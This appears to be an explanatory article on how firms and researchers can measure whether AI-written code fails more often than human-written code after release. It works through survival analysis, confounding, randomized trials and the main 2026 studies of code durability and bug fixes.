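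Researchers had this problem in an early trial of monitoring for the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses health records to look for side effects. They expected the older whole-cell vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough to cause more seizures than the newer acellular one, but the data appeared to show the opposite. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes this to strong trends in seizure rates over time, most likely because clinics had started to record more data.

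The firm can look for drift in failures that AI-written changes could not have caused, such as those in parts of the software last edited before the firm adopted AI. If there are also more of these failures than expected for code of that age, something other than AI authorship has changed.

### What each approach costs and misses

To monitor its overall failure rate, a firm needs only a count of changes, a count of failures and a past rate based on the same definitions. It doesn't have to install recorders on every engineer's computer or trace each failure to an author. But the past rate has to come from work done before the firm adopted AI tools, and a firm that did so years ago may no longer have usable data from that period.

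The total also includes harm that a comparison by label can miss. Suppose AI tools produce so many changes that reviewers hurry, and the failure rate of human-written changes rises from 2% to 2.5%. AI-written changes fail 3% of the time and make up half the work. The firm now has 55 failures per cohort of 2,000 changes, 15 more than before. The comparison by label shows only 5 extra failures, because human-written changes now fail more often too. The rate ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so AI-written work seems to have improved relative to human-written work, even though customers have more outages.

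However, the firm could not tell from the total whether the extra 15 failures came from AI-written code, rushed reviews, a new product or the loss of experienced staff. It might restrict AI tools when it needed more reviewers. Authorship labels narrow the search, and records of the model version narrow it further, because the firm can then run a separate chart for each model. But each chart covers fewer changes, so it takes longer to give a signal.

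Missed labels distort the comparison most when AI writes most of the work. In the table, they raise the number of cohorts needed from 9 to 76 when AI's share is 90%.

Even complete authorship labels are not enough when people write very few changes. When AI writes 90% of changes, the firm has only 200 human-written changes a month for comparison. At 99%, it has 20 and would need about 82 cohorts to detect the rise in failures. Those few changes may also be unusual, perhaps emergency repairs or tasks that AI could not do, which would make the comparison unfair.

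METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had a similar problem when it tried to measure how much AI tools speed up programmers. Many developers opted out, and those most enthusiastic about AI would no longer work without it, according to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*. A firm can prevent this by randomly assigning a small share of suitable tasks to people, if it accepts slower work. Otherwise it can compare one AI model with another, which is often more practical for a firm that does not intend to give up AI tools.

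Monitoring total failures works best when AI writes most of a firm's changes, which is also when authorship labels are least useful for detecting a rise. Such a firm could use the total as its main alarm and the labels to investigate the cause. A firm that has only begun to use AI depends on labels, because failures in AI-written changes will barely raise its total.

### Why executives' survey answers are not failure rates

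Several companies that sell software tools have surveyed managers about failures caused by AI-written code. For New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026), a research firm surveyed 200 US managers and executives at companies that use AI to write software. Of these, 82% had experienced at least one production failure tied to AI-generated code in the previous six months. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a similar figure, 81%, from a survey of 300 engineering leaders by the debugging company Undo.

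These are shares of companies, and nearly every company that ships enough code will have a failure at some point. If AI-written changes fail at the same 2% rate as human-written ones, a company that merges 85 of them has an 82% chance of at least one failure. The invented firm merges that many in three days, so it would have answered yes even if its AI-written changes failed half as often as its human-written ones. A large share of yes answers could therefore occur whether AI-written code is worse than, equal to or better than human-written code.

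New Relic also reports that 78% of respondents had seen the number of production incidents increase over 12 months. The web page advertising the report shortens this to "78% more incidents", confusing the share of managers who saw an increase with the size of the increase. The original figure doesn't account for the number of changes released either, and New Relic found that companies were releasing software more often. If the invented firm went from 1,500 to 2,000 changes a month with the same failure rate per change, it would have a third more failures and could truthfully report an increase.

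New Relic's survey gives no matching failure figures for human-written code, but 94% of respondents rated AI-generated code as higher in quality than human-written code. The answers can't establish New Relic's conclusion that AI-written code looks better in review and performs worse in use, though it may be true, because respondents compared AI-written code with human-written code when they rated quality and this year with last year when they reported on failures.

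The respondents were also poorly placed to identify the cause of each failure, because they were managers with authority to buy software and few would have personally traced a failure to the change that caused it. A failure "tied to" or "linked to" AI could be one in which AI only gave advice, and news stories about AI-caused outages may make managers quicker to suspect AI. The sellers also have an interest in the results, since New Relic sells tools for monitoring live software and recommends such tools as the remedy.

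The percentages of code reported in these surveys need the same caution. Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026) states that 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production, but this figure comes from a survey of 200 leaders of operations teams, not from a count of code changes.

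## How AI-written and human-written code have fared after release

Several research teams have gone beyond surveys and followed code after developers merged it. The best evidence would be a count of failures in use for each author class, divided by exposure. The main studies of 2026 instead count other events recorded in a project's history or a company's systems. Some of these events are much closer to a failure than others.

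| Event | How it relates to a failure in use |
|---|---|
| Later edit to a line | Often unrelated, since people also edit code to add features or tidy it |
| Warning from a program that checks code | A possible defect, which may never cause a failure |
| Failed build | A problem caught before release |
| Bug fix | Someone found a defect, perhaps before it caused a failure |
| Revert | Someone undid a change, usually soon after merging it |
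| Extra computing or memory use | A real cost, but not a failure |

Edits are the easiest of these to count but the least informative, because code that nobody has touched for a year may be reliable, may be unused, or may contain a latent defect like the one in Microsoft's July fix.

### Survival analysis applied to code

Most lines of code are still unchanged when a study ends, so they are censored observations, meaning their full lifespans are unknown. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, includes the time each line was observed even if the line didn't change.

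The Kaplan-Meier curve estimates the share of items that have had no event by time *t*. At each time *t<sub>i</sub>* when events occur, the analyst divides the number of events, *d<sub>i</sub>*, by the number of items still under observation, *n<sub>i</sub>*. The estimate is the product of the shares that remain:

*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d<sub>i</sub>*/*n<sub>i</sub>*), for all *t<sub>i</sub>* up to *t*

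Suppose the invented firm follows 1,000 human-written changes, and five fail in the first three months. Developers then delete 195 others for unrelated reasons, which leaves 800. Four of those fail in the next three months. The estimate is

(1 − 5/1,000) × (1 − 4/800) = 0.990

so 1.0% of changes fail within six months. Dividing the nine failures by 1,000 would give 0.9%, because it treats the deleted changes as if they had been in use the whole time. Leaving them out altogether would give 1.1%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is correct only if the deleted changes would have failed as often as the rest. If developers tend to delete the code they trust least, it is too low.

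To compare two groups, researchers usually fit a Cox model. The hazard, *h*(*t*), is the rate at which items that have had no event so far have one at age *t*. The model assumes that one group's hazard is a fixed multiple of the other's:

*h*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) = *HR* × *h*<sub>human</sub>(*t*)

*HR* is the hazard ratio. An *HR* of 1.5 for edits means that an unchanged AI-written line is 50% more likely to be edited on any given day than an unchanged human-written line of the same age. The analyst doesn't need to know how the hazard changes with age, because the model compares each item that has an event with the others still under observation at that age.

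The hazard ratio often changes over time, however. In the earlier growth-curve example, the ratio for the firm's AI-written changes would start at 0.6 and pass 1 after a little over four months. Rahman and colleagues found the opposite shift for edits to code by human-supervised agents. The ratio was 1.20 in the first 30 days, which could be due to chance, and 0.45 from day 30 to day 90. A single hazard ratio averages over such periods, so a short study may report a difference that later disappears or reverses.

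Competing risks also complicate the comparison, because once developers rewrite a line to add a feature, nobody can later fix a bug in the original. Suppose two groups of lines are equally faulty, but developers rewrite half of one group just after release. That group will have about half as many bug fixes as the other. Researchers can treat rewritten lines as censored and compare the rate of bug fixes among the lines that remain, or they can use a Fine-Gray model to compare the share of all lines that a bug fix eventually changes. The first approach is better for comparing how faulty the code is, and the second for predicting how much repair work it will need.

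Lines in the same repository also tend to change together. In one project that Rahman and colleagues describe, a single commit restyled 128 lines written by the agent Devin. An analysis that treats lines as independent would count that one decision as 128 events. Projects differ greatly in how much of each kind of code changes. In one repository, later commits changed 17% of the AI-written lines and 93% of the human-written ones, while in another they changed 73% and 1%.

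If lines come in groups of *m*, and two lines in the same group have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of a simple average is larger than for independent lines by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With 3,000 lines per repository and a correlation of only 0.1 between lines in the same repository, 600,000 lines carry about as much information as 2,000 independent ones. Researchers can account for this by clustering the standard errors by repository, which widens the confidence intervals. They can also stratify the Cox model by repository, so that it compares AI-written lines only with human-written lines in the same repository.

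### More bug fixes in 182 open-source projects

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed the lines that developers and AI agents added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. They identified AI-written commits by names, email addresses and signatures, so AI work without these traces counted as human-written. For each line, they found the commit, if any, that first changed or removed it. They classified that commit's purpose using rules based on its message and the types of file it changed, and used a language model for unclear cases. They fitted Cox models stratified by repository and adjusted for file type, with clustered standard errors.

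AI-written lines changed at about the same overall rate as human-written ones (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% interval 0.85 to 1.45). The raw share of lines still unchanged at the end was higher for AI-written code, at 76% compared with 66% for human-written code, but the AI-written lines were younger on average and had had less time to change. The raw figures also mix projects with very different habits.

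The reasons for the changes differed more than the overall rates did. AI-written lines were more likely to undergo corrective changes, which include bug fixes, security fixes and reverts, with a hazard ratio of 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). For bug fixes alone, the ratio was 1.51 (1.06 to 2.16). The estimates for security fixes and reverts were also above 1, but too uncertain to establish a difference. The Fine-Gray model gave a similar result for corrective changes, 1.46, so competing risks don't explain the difference. AI-written lines were less likely to change for reasons such as formatting or build settings, which helps explain why the overall rates were similar.

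Bug-fixing commits changed 4.0% of AI-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines within 180 days after the code was merged. These percentages are not defect rates, because a bug fix often changes lines that were not faulty, for instance when it renames a function they call.

The gap in bug fixes between AI-written and human-written code opened soon after merging, and the two curves then ran roughly parallel. This suggests that much of the excess came from defects that surfaced quickly. The evidence isn't firm, because Xia and Miller found no clear difference between the early and late hazard ratios when they split the data at 21 days. They also had at most 13 months of data on any line of code.

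AI agents wrote close to half of the bug-fix changes to AI-written lines, and people wrote the rest. Xia and Miller also ran automated checkers on every commit. Per line of source code, AI-written commits introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings as human-written ones, and 1.51 times as many of the most severe kind.

A separate analysis followed each repository from month to month. When the AI-written share of a repository's code was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one month, the odds that a commit in the next month was corrective were about 8% higher. For a project where 20% of commits are corrective, that means a rise to about 21%. The increase was similar for commits by people alone. The model adjusted for differences between repositories and for the number of commits, but Xia and Miller mention no adjustment for calendar month, so anything else that increased corrective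 work during the year, such as better bug-finding tools, could have contributed.

They also examined why results varied so much between projects. The hazard ratio for AI-written lines was about 6% higher for each 10-point increase in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review. This does not show that review prevents bugs, because the hazard ratio covered changes of every kind, not just corrective ones, and projects that skip review may rewrite AI-written code more freely. The interval also barely excluded zero effect, and all six project characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation.

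Xia and Miller add that limited testing pointed in the same direction, though not significantly. Their estimate appears to show the opposite, because projects in which tests made up more of the changed files had a higher hazard ratio for AI-written lines.

### Fewer reverts but higher running costs at Google

Tran and colleagues had better authorship data, from Google's log of which tool produced each byte. They examined 3.52 million changes from April 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, AI's share of new code in the main languages rose from 29% to 69%. Their figures on how the code fared cover only C++, a language common in software where speed matters.

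| Outcome for C++ changes | AI-written relative to human-written |
|---|---|
| Review threads that block submission until someone resolves them | 1.92 |
| All review comments | 1.39 |
| Build failures | About 1.3 |
| Errors found by sanitizers, which check for faults such as memory errors while a program runs | About 1.3 |
| Reverts | About 0.9 |

These ratios are not adjusted for the size of the change. The median AI-written change was 89 lines long and the median human-written one was 33, and a longer change gives reviewers more to comment on and has more places for a mistake. Size could therefore explain some or all of the excess build failures among AI-written changes. The slightly lower revert rate for AI-written changes is more impressive given that they were larger.

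Tran and colleagues conclude that reviewers and automated checks catch fatal errors before or during release. That may be true of errors that appear quickly, but reverts are a poor measure of delayed failures. Engineers usually revert a change when they notice a problem soon and can undo the change cleanly. A count of reverts could therefore have left out Microsoft's July fix, which was too old to revert quickly.

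Differences in computing and memory use took longer to appear. Tran and colleagues compared about 6,000 functions written mostly by AI with a similar number written mostly by people, matched by how much developers had edited them. By early 2026, the AI-written functions' computing use had grown to 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times for the human-written ones, a difference of about 5%. Memory use had grown to 1.36 and 1.25 times its starting level, which Tran and colleagues give as a difference of about 8%. They measured each function's use as a share of its application's total, so general growth in traffic doesn't explain the gap.

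Differences in the code are a plausible cause. AI-written C++ used loops about twice as often as human-written C++ and called the standard library's expert-optimized routines much less often. It also had 39% more warnings about unnecessary copying and memory allocation, but 6% fewer about correctness and safety. Some of the inefficiency may be avoidable. When the researchers had an AI agent rewrite 50 functions, naming the specific inefficiencies in the instructions reduced the warnings from 1.26 to 1.12 per function.

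Google pays the higher computing bills, so they are the most direct measure of harm in these studies. But the evidence is observational, and engineers may have used AI more on functions whose workload was about to grow for other reasons.

### How long AI-introduced warnings last

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked warnings from automated code checkers. They ran the checkers on the files before and after each of 302,579 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 repositories. They counted a warning as AI-introduced if it was new and on a line that the commit had changed. They found 484,366 such warnings, all from about 9% of the commits. Most (89%) concerned code that is hard to maintain, such as unused variables, while 6% concerned correctness and 5% security.

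They then checked which warnings remained in the latest version of each project.

| Time since the commit | Warnings followed | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |
| All | 464,900 | 22.7% |

The share of warnings still present does not fall with age, as it would if developers kept removing old ones at a steady rate. This could mean that most removals happen within weeks and that warnings which survive that period tend to stay. But each row describes different commits, so the rows don't form a survival curve, which would have to follow the same commits over time.

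Some removals may not be repairs, because a warning counts as removed if someone deletes or rewrites the whole file. Liu and colleagues also searched every branch of each repository, including work that developers may never have merged. Warnings in abandoned branches would apparently count as removed too.

The delay before a fix can vary widely. Devin added a call in the web-scraping tool Firecrawl that used an undefined variable, which crashes the program whenever that line runs. The maintainer fixed it after 42 days. In December 2024, Devin wrote a web request without a time limit in another project, so the program could wait forever for a reply. That code was still there when the researchers checked.

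Liu and colleagues had no human-written comparison group, because they did not trust commits without AI traces to be free of AI, so their figures can't show whether 22.7% is high or low. The AI-written commits removed slightly more maintainability warnings than they introduced, but introduced about 1.5 times as many security warnings as they removed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the warnings by hand and found that 86% described real problems.

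### Results that favor AI-written code or find no difference

In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by AI agents with 2,275 by people in popular Python projects, taking equal numbers from each project and period. They then traced later bugs to the commits that introduced them. The agents' pull requests were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not significant.

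This outcome is closer to harm than an edit is, and the matching makes the comparison fairer than one across all projects. But errors in tracing tend to make two groups look alike, as they did for the invented firm. Codex had written about three quarters of the merged AI pull requests in the full dataset. The researchers finished collecting data in November 2025, six months after OpenAI released Codex, so the study probably missed defects in both groups that take longer to surface.

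Shafique's AI-written Linux utilities were also about as reliable as the originals, but small utilities with well-known behavior are easier to write than most commercial software.

Rahman and colleagues used language models to classify the commits that later edited AI-written and human-written code. After correcting for classification errors, they found that about 24% of the commits were corrective for both kinds of code. Because this figure is a share of edits rather than a rate per line, it can't by itself show which kind of code needed more fixes. But they also found no clear sign that AI-written code was edited more often overall, so their data give little reason to think it needed more fixes.

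Other results are less favorable to AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues report that, in a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, the odds that a pull request needed a confirmed fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for AI agents as for people. Popescu and colleagues found that human-written lines lasted longer than lines from each of five agents, though the differences were small. All these researchers studied open-source projects and many of the same tools, so some of the disagreement may come from their methods.

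### Eighty-eight analyses of the same lines

Rahman and colleagues analyzed one set of code in 88 ways. The set contained 854,139 lines from 215 repositories, taken from 2,802 pull requests all merged before August 2025, and they recorded edits until the end of that year. Half of the analyses compared human-written code with code by Devin, which works largely on its own. The other half compared human-written code with code by Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which people supervise to varying degrees.

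Reasonable choices led to opposite conclusions about Devin. The table shows some of the hazard ratios for edits, where a value below 1 means developers edited Devin's code later than human-written code.

| How the researchers measured Devin's code | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each line counts once | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Each pull request counts once | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Each block of consecutive lines counts once | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |
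| Each line, including third-party and generated files | 0.39 | 0.15 to 1.04 |
| Each line, without the largest pull request | 1.42 | 0.87 to 2.34 |
| Each line, with at least eight months of observation | 1.70 | 1.00 to 2.90 |
| A sample of lines from each pull request | 1.29 | 0.90 to 1.85 |
| The same sample, tracked by line number | 0.99 | 0.74 to 1.33 |
| Each line, compared only within repositories | 1.06 | 0.41 to 2.08 |

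One pull request explains several of these differences. It contained 36,537 lines, or 42% of all Devin's code in the study, and developers had edited only 5% of them by the end. It therefore makes Devin's code look durable when every line counts equally, but has no more influence than any other pull request when each pull request counts equally. Requiring eight months of observation excluded it and 141 others because Devin had written them too recently. The hazard ratio rose because of these exclusions, and observing the remaining code for longer made almost no difference.

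Third-party and generated files distorted the results for human-written code. Including them raised the share of human-written lines with an edit from 25% to 47%. Nearly all the lines in these files came from human pull requests, and most were in one file that a program had assembled from other code. Regenerating such a file may make every line in it appear to have changed.

Tracking code by line number counts a line as edited even if someone only inserted text above it or renamed the file. When one of the researchers checked 299 lines by hand, only about 36% of the edits this method reported were real, compared with 99% for a method that follows the line's content. A firm that measures how long AI-written code lasts could therefore get a result that depends mostly on its tracking software.

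The treatment of uncertainty mattered even more. Treating every line as independent shrinks the interval for the first row of the table to 0.88 to 0.91, which would look like firm evidence that Devin's code lasts longer. Of the 22 analyses that compared Devin's code with human-written code across all repositories, 15 found that developers edited Devin's code significantly sooner when each line or other unit was treated as independent, but only three did after clustering by repository. When the researchers shuffled the labels on the pull requests 500 times, so that any difference would be due to chance, about a third of the shuffles produced at least three such results.

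None of the 22 within-repository comparisons showed a significant difference between Devin's code and human-written code. This is weak evidence that Devin's code lasts as long, because only 31 repositories contained both kinds. With so few, the researchers could reliably detect only a hazard ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13, so developers could have edited Devin's code twice as often as human-written code without the analysis showing it.

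Results for the supervised agents were more consistent. The hazard ratio was below 1 in 42 of 44 analyses. After clustering, their code went unedited significantly longer than human-written code in 24 analyses and significantly shorter in one. That is more than chance would produce, though it came mainly from Copilot, whose hazard ratio within repositories was 0.65 (0.46 to 0.95). This doesn't show that Copilot's code is more reliable, since developers may have edited it less because it was in less active parts of the projects or did simpler jobs. But adjusting for the age and recent activity of the files barely changed the overall result for supervised agents.

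### The dispute over corrective changes

The choice of classifier affects the most important finding here, Xia and Miller's higher rate of corrective changes in AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues repeated that analysis on their own data. Labels based mainly on keywords in commit messages gave a hazard ratio of 0.68, so AI-written code seemed to need fewer fixes. Labels from language models gave 1.37, close to Xia and Miller's 1.49. Neither the 0.68 nor the 1.37 was statistically significant.

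The language models' labels are more credible than the keyword labels because they agree more closely with labels assigned by a person. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.7 against the person's labels, roughly the same as two people scored against each other. The keywords scored 0.38. Many of their errors came from commits that began with "fix:" but did something else, such as restyling code.

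Xia and Miller's classifier scored 0.94 on 100 commits that one of them had labeled, so their rules may be much better than the keywords in the later test. But 0.94 is well above the 0.68 that two people achieved in Rahman and colleagues' data, though those data covered different categories and commits. Having a second person label a larger sample would show whether the classifier is that accurate.

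The repeat analysis doesn't refute Xia and Miller, because it used older code, followed it for less time, and still gave an estimate in the same direction with the better labels. Their result is the best available evidence that AI-written code needs more bug fixes, but its interval runs from 5% more corrective changes to more than twice as many, and the result could change if other researchers labeled the commits differently.

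Rahman and colleagues also repeated the comparisons of individual agents by Kraishan and by Popescu and colleagues. When they compared code only within the same repository, most of the differences between agents and people disappeared.

### A checklist for comparing code after release

Rahman and colleagues turned their results into ten recommendations, which in shortened form are:

1. Follow each line by its content instead of its position, and confirm that each edit is real.
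2. Remove third-party and generated files, keep all the other lines, and report results both per line and per pull request.
3. Separate changes in content from deletions and formatting. In their data, 19% of the edits that altered a line changed only its spacing.
4. Classify the purpose of edits with a language model, and check it against human labels.
5. Compare code within repositories, and report the smallest difference the study could have detected.
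6. Cluster the standard errors by repository.
7. State how long the study followed the code, and which code that requirement excluded.
8. Explain how the study counted who maintains the code. In their data, people made 88% of the commits that edited AI-written code. Xia and Miller, who counted lines and had later data, found that AI commits made nearly half of the changes.
9. Check whether the hazard ratio changes over time.
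10. Publish the results of every reasonable combination of choices, not just one.

A firm that counts failures in use avoids the problems of tracking lines and classifying edits, but it still has to decide what counts as one event. Suppose 12 of the invented firm's 30 monthly failures in AI-written changes came from the same missing check, which a coding model had left out of 12 services. If the other 18 failures and the 20 in human-written changes each had a different cause, counting causes instead of failures would lower the ratio of AI-written to human-written from 1.5 (30 to 20) to 0.95 (19 to 20).

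Both figures are correct. The figure of 1.5 measures the harm, because customers experienced 30 failures. The lower figure measures how often each kind of work produced a new kind of mistake, and it suggests that the firm could remove much of the excess by finding and fixing one fault. The firm should also widen the interval around 1.5, because the 12 related failures are not independent evidence about AI-written code.

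## Separating the effect of AI authorship from other causes

In most studies of merged code, developers chose which work to give to AI. If they gave it harder tasks than they kept for themselves, AI-written code could need more fixes even if the tools were as reliable as people. Giving it easier tasks could hide a real problem in a simple comparison. To isolate the effect of AI authorship, an investigator has to define the comparison exactly, then find or create data in which other differences don't account for the result.

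### The same task, done by a person instead

For any one task, let *Y*(AI) be 1 if the change would cause a failure within a year when AI writes it, and 0 if not. Let *Y*(human) be the same for a change that a person writes to do the same task. The effect of AI authorship is the average of

*Y*(AI) − *Y*(human)

over all the tasks that AI did. The firm can observe only *Y*(AI) for those tasks, so it has to estimate *Y*(human) from other work.

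Comparing AI-written work with human work requires defining both the person and the AI. The person should be whoever would otherwise have done the task, who may be more or less skilled than the firm's average developer. The AI needs defining because agents vary. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that coding agents differed more from each other than from people on several measures of quality and maintenance. How a team instructs its agents may matter too, since *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links written rules for agents, stored with the code, to a smaller loss of quality after adoption. A firm's estimate therefore applies to the tools it used and the way it used them.

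### Confounders and steps on the causal path

A confounder affects both who writes a change and whether the change fails. The table lists four that matter in most firms.

| Confounder | How it can affect who writes the change | How it can affect failures |
|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Developers may give AI the routine tasks and keep the hard ones | Hard tasks leave more room for mistakes |
| Age of the code | Developers may use AI more in new projects | A change to old code can break something that nobody remembers |
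| Developer's experience | Beginners may rely on AI more, or the best developers may adopt it first | Experienced developers may notice more problems |
| Team | Some teams adopt AI early and others late | Teams differ in their tests, reviews and products |

AI-written and human-written changes can differ greatly in who makes them and how old the code is. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. Early adopters had already been merging nearly two standard deviations more work than their colleagues. Adoption raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. A simple comparison of AI-written and human-written changes at that company would partly compare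 new code with old code, and prolific developers with everyone else.

Larger changes and hurried reviews are not confounders, because they come after the choice of author. At the same company, the median AI-written pull request had 66 changed lines and the median for other pull requests was 41. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. If AI writes longer changes and longer changes fail more often, the extra failures are part of the effect of AI authorship, and comparing only changes of equal length removes them from the estimate. For the same reason, He and colleagues kept the effect of changes in code review in their estimate. Comparing changes of equal length can still show whether AI-written code is worse line for line, but not whether the firm would have had fewer failures without it.

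The length of a code change is hard to adjust for because big tasks lead to long changes whoever does them, and AI may also write more code than a task needs. The firm can separate these two causes by estimating the size of each task before deciding whether AI or a person will do it. The analyst then adjusts for that estimate instead of the final line count.

Differences in rejection rates can also distort comparisons between merged AI-written and human-written changes. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) cites a study in which projects accepted 35% to 64% of pull requests from AI agents, depending on the agent, and 77% of those from people. Merged AI-written changes have therefore been more heavily selected. If people redo the tasks on which AI failed, the merged AI-written changes will also come from easier tasks.

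### When AI gets the easier tasks

Suppose the invented firm gives AI most of its easy tasks, but within each kind of task, AI-written changes still fail 1.5 times as often as human-written ones.

| Tasks | AI-written changes | Failures | Human-written changes | Failures | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 6 (0.75%) | 400 | 2 (0.5%) | 1.5 |
| Hard | 200 | 9 (4.5%) | 600 | 18 (3%) | 1.5 |
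| All | 1,000 | 15 (1.5%) | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 0.75 |

The bottom row makes AI-written work look 25% safer. To correct this, the analyst applies the human failure rates to the tasks that AI did:

800 × 0.005 + 200 × 0.03 = 10 failures

AI-written changes caused 15 failures, so the excess is 5. The firm would have concluded from the crude totals that AI had prevented 5 failures, when it had added 5.

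The size of the excess depends on which tasks AI is given. If the firm gave AI the 1,000 tasks that people had been doing, it could expect 30 failures from them instead of 20. The rate ratio would still be 1.5, but the excess would be 10 because more of those tasks are hard.

The correction works only if the firm recorded each task's difficulty before the work began, because someone who grades a task after an outage will probably call it hard.

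### Random assignment

Random assignment controls for every confounder, including those nobody has thought of. The firm defines a task, then a computer randomly assigns it to AI or a person. Reviewers and testers work as usual. If a developer gives up on the AI tool and finishes the task by hand, it should stay in the AI group, because the tasks on which AI gets stuck are probably the hard ones.

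To detect a rise from 2% to 3% with 80% power, using the same one-sided test as before, the firm needs about 3,000 tasks in each group. Collecting them takes three months if the firm randomizes all its work, or two and a half years if it randomizes only a tenth. In either case, the firm then needs a year of follow-up.

Randomizing individual tasks can't reveal harm that spreads between them, as when there are so many AI-written changes that reviewers hurry through human-written ones. Randomizing whole teams avoids this problem if teams don't share reviewers, but it takes many teams. In Alenezi's computer simulation of software teams, detecting the modeled effect on stability took about 50 teams, and detecting whether that effect varied with a team's engineering capability took about 400.

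Two experiments have come close to this design, although neither counted failures in use. In *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), developers added a feature to a Java web application, about half of them with AI assistance, producing 76 sets of code. Then 75 other developers extended that code without AI. They took a median of 136 minutes when the code had been written with AI and 173 when it hadn't. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.56), and the 95% interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for code written with AI. The quality of the extended code didn't differ significantly either.

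Borg and colleagues randomized who extended which code, but the original authors chose whether to use AI. The AI group had more Java beginners, which could have made its code worse for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers used a graph of the causal links to decide what to adjust for, and chose the original author's Java skill and habitual use of AI. After this adjustment, code by habitual AI users took an estimated 13% less time to extend, with an interval from 46% less to 33% more.

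The experiment was also too small to show that the two kinds of code were equally easy to extend. The researchers wanted 128 people for the second phase. With the 75 they got, they had a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The developers worked in late 2024 and early 2025, mostly with assistants that suggest code or answer questions, not with today's agents.

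Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, controlled the task more tightly. They took 1,377 tasks from public coding benchmarks, emptied some functions in each project, and had an AI agent write them again. They kept only versions that passed the tests of existing behavior. The same agent then attempted a follow-on task, such as a bug fix, once on its own version and once on the human original.

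Agents did worse on follow-on tasks when building on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and test set, by up to 13.1 percentage points, and better in three. In 454 cases, an agent completed the follow-on task with only one of the two versions, and in 64% of these it was the human-written one. Standard measures of complexity didn't explain the gap. A better predictor was whether the agent that wrote the code had changed how it checked inputs or handled errors, for instance by returning a default value where the human code would have reported an error. Code with such a change can pass every test and cause trouble only when someone builds on it.

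This is better evidence about delayed harm than the null result in *Echoes of AI*, at least for firms whose agents extend code that other agents wrote. But the human versions were the projects' real code, which the models may have seen in training, and the follow-on tasks were originally written for that code. Both would favor the human versions. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are also no longer current.

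### Staggered rollouts and difference-in-differences

A firm that won't randomize can still learn from a rollout in which teams adopt AI at different times. Suppose the failure rate of changes from adopting teams rises from 2.0% to 2.6%, while that of teams still waiting rises from 1.8% to 1.9%. The difference-in-differences estimate is

(2.6 − 2.0) − (1.9 − 1.8) = 0.5 percentage points

The two groups can start at different rates, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI, the adopters' rate would have changed by the same 0.1 points as the others'. Nobody can observe that, but an analyst can check whether the two groups' rates moved together before adoption. The assumption fails if teams adopt AI just as they start a risky new product.

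The 0.5 points are an average over all of the adopting teams' changes. If AI wrote half of them and the human-written half was unaffected, the effect on the AI-written half is one point, the same as the gap between 3% and 2%. The firm also has to follow each monthly cohort for a year. Once the last team has adopted AI, later changes have no comparison group.

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), He, Miller and colleagues applied this design to 806 open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor settings file. For comparison, they chose 1,380 projects that never added such a file but had the same main programming language and a similar history of activity. They fitted a model to the months without Cursor, used it to predict how each adopter would have developed without the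 tool, and subtracted the prediction from what happened.

| Outcome | Average change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +29%, all in the first two months |
| Duplicated code | +7% (not significant) |
| Warnings from a code checker | +30%, lasting |
| Code complexity | +42%, lasting |

The adopters and the comparison projects had followed similar trends before adoption, and the rises in warnings and complexity were larger in projects with heavier Cursor use. Both findings support the conclusion that Cursor caused the rises. However, a settings file shows only that someone set up the tool, and many projects in both groups probably used other AI tools. The estimates therefore compare adopting Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, not with work by people alone. They also concern warnings and complexity, which are not themselves failures.

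Much of the rise in warnings came from having more code. In a separate model that held project size constant, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, though complexity was still about 9% higher. By the reasoning above, the 30% rise is the total effect, and the second model shows how it came about. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), a later study with a similar design, found that autonomous agents raised warnings and complexity in every setting it examined but meaningfully sped up development only in projects new to AI.

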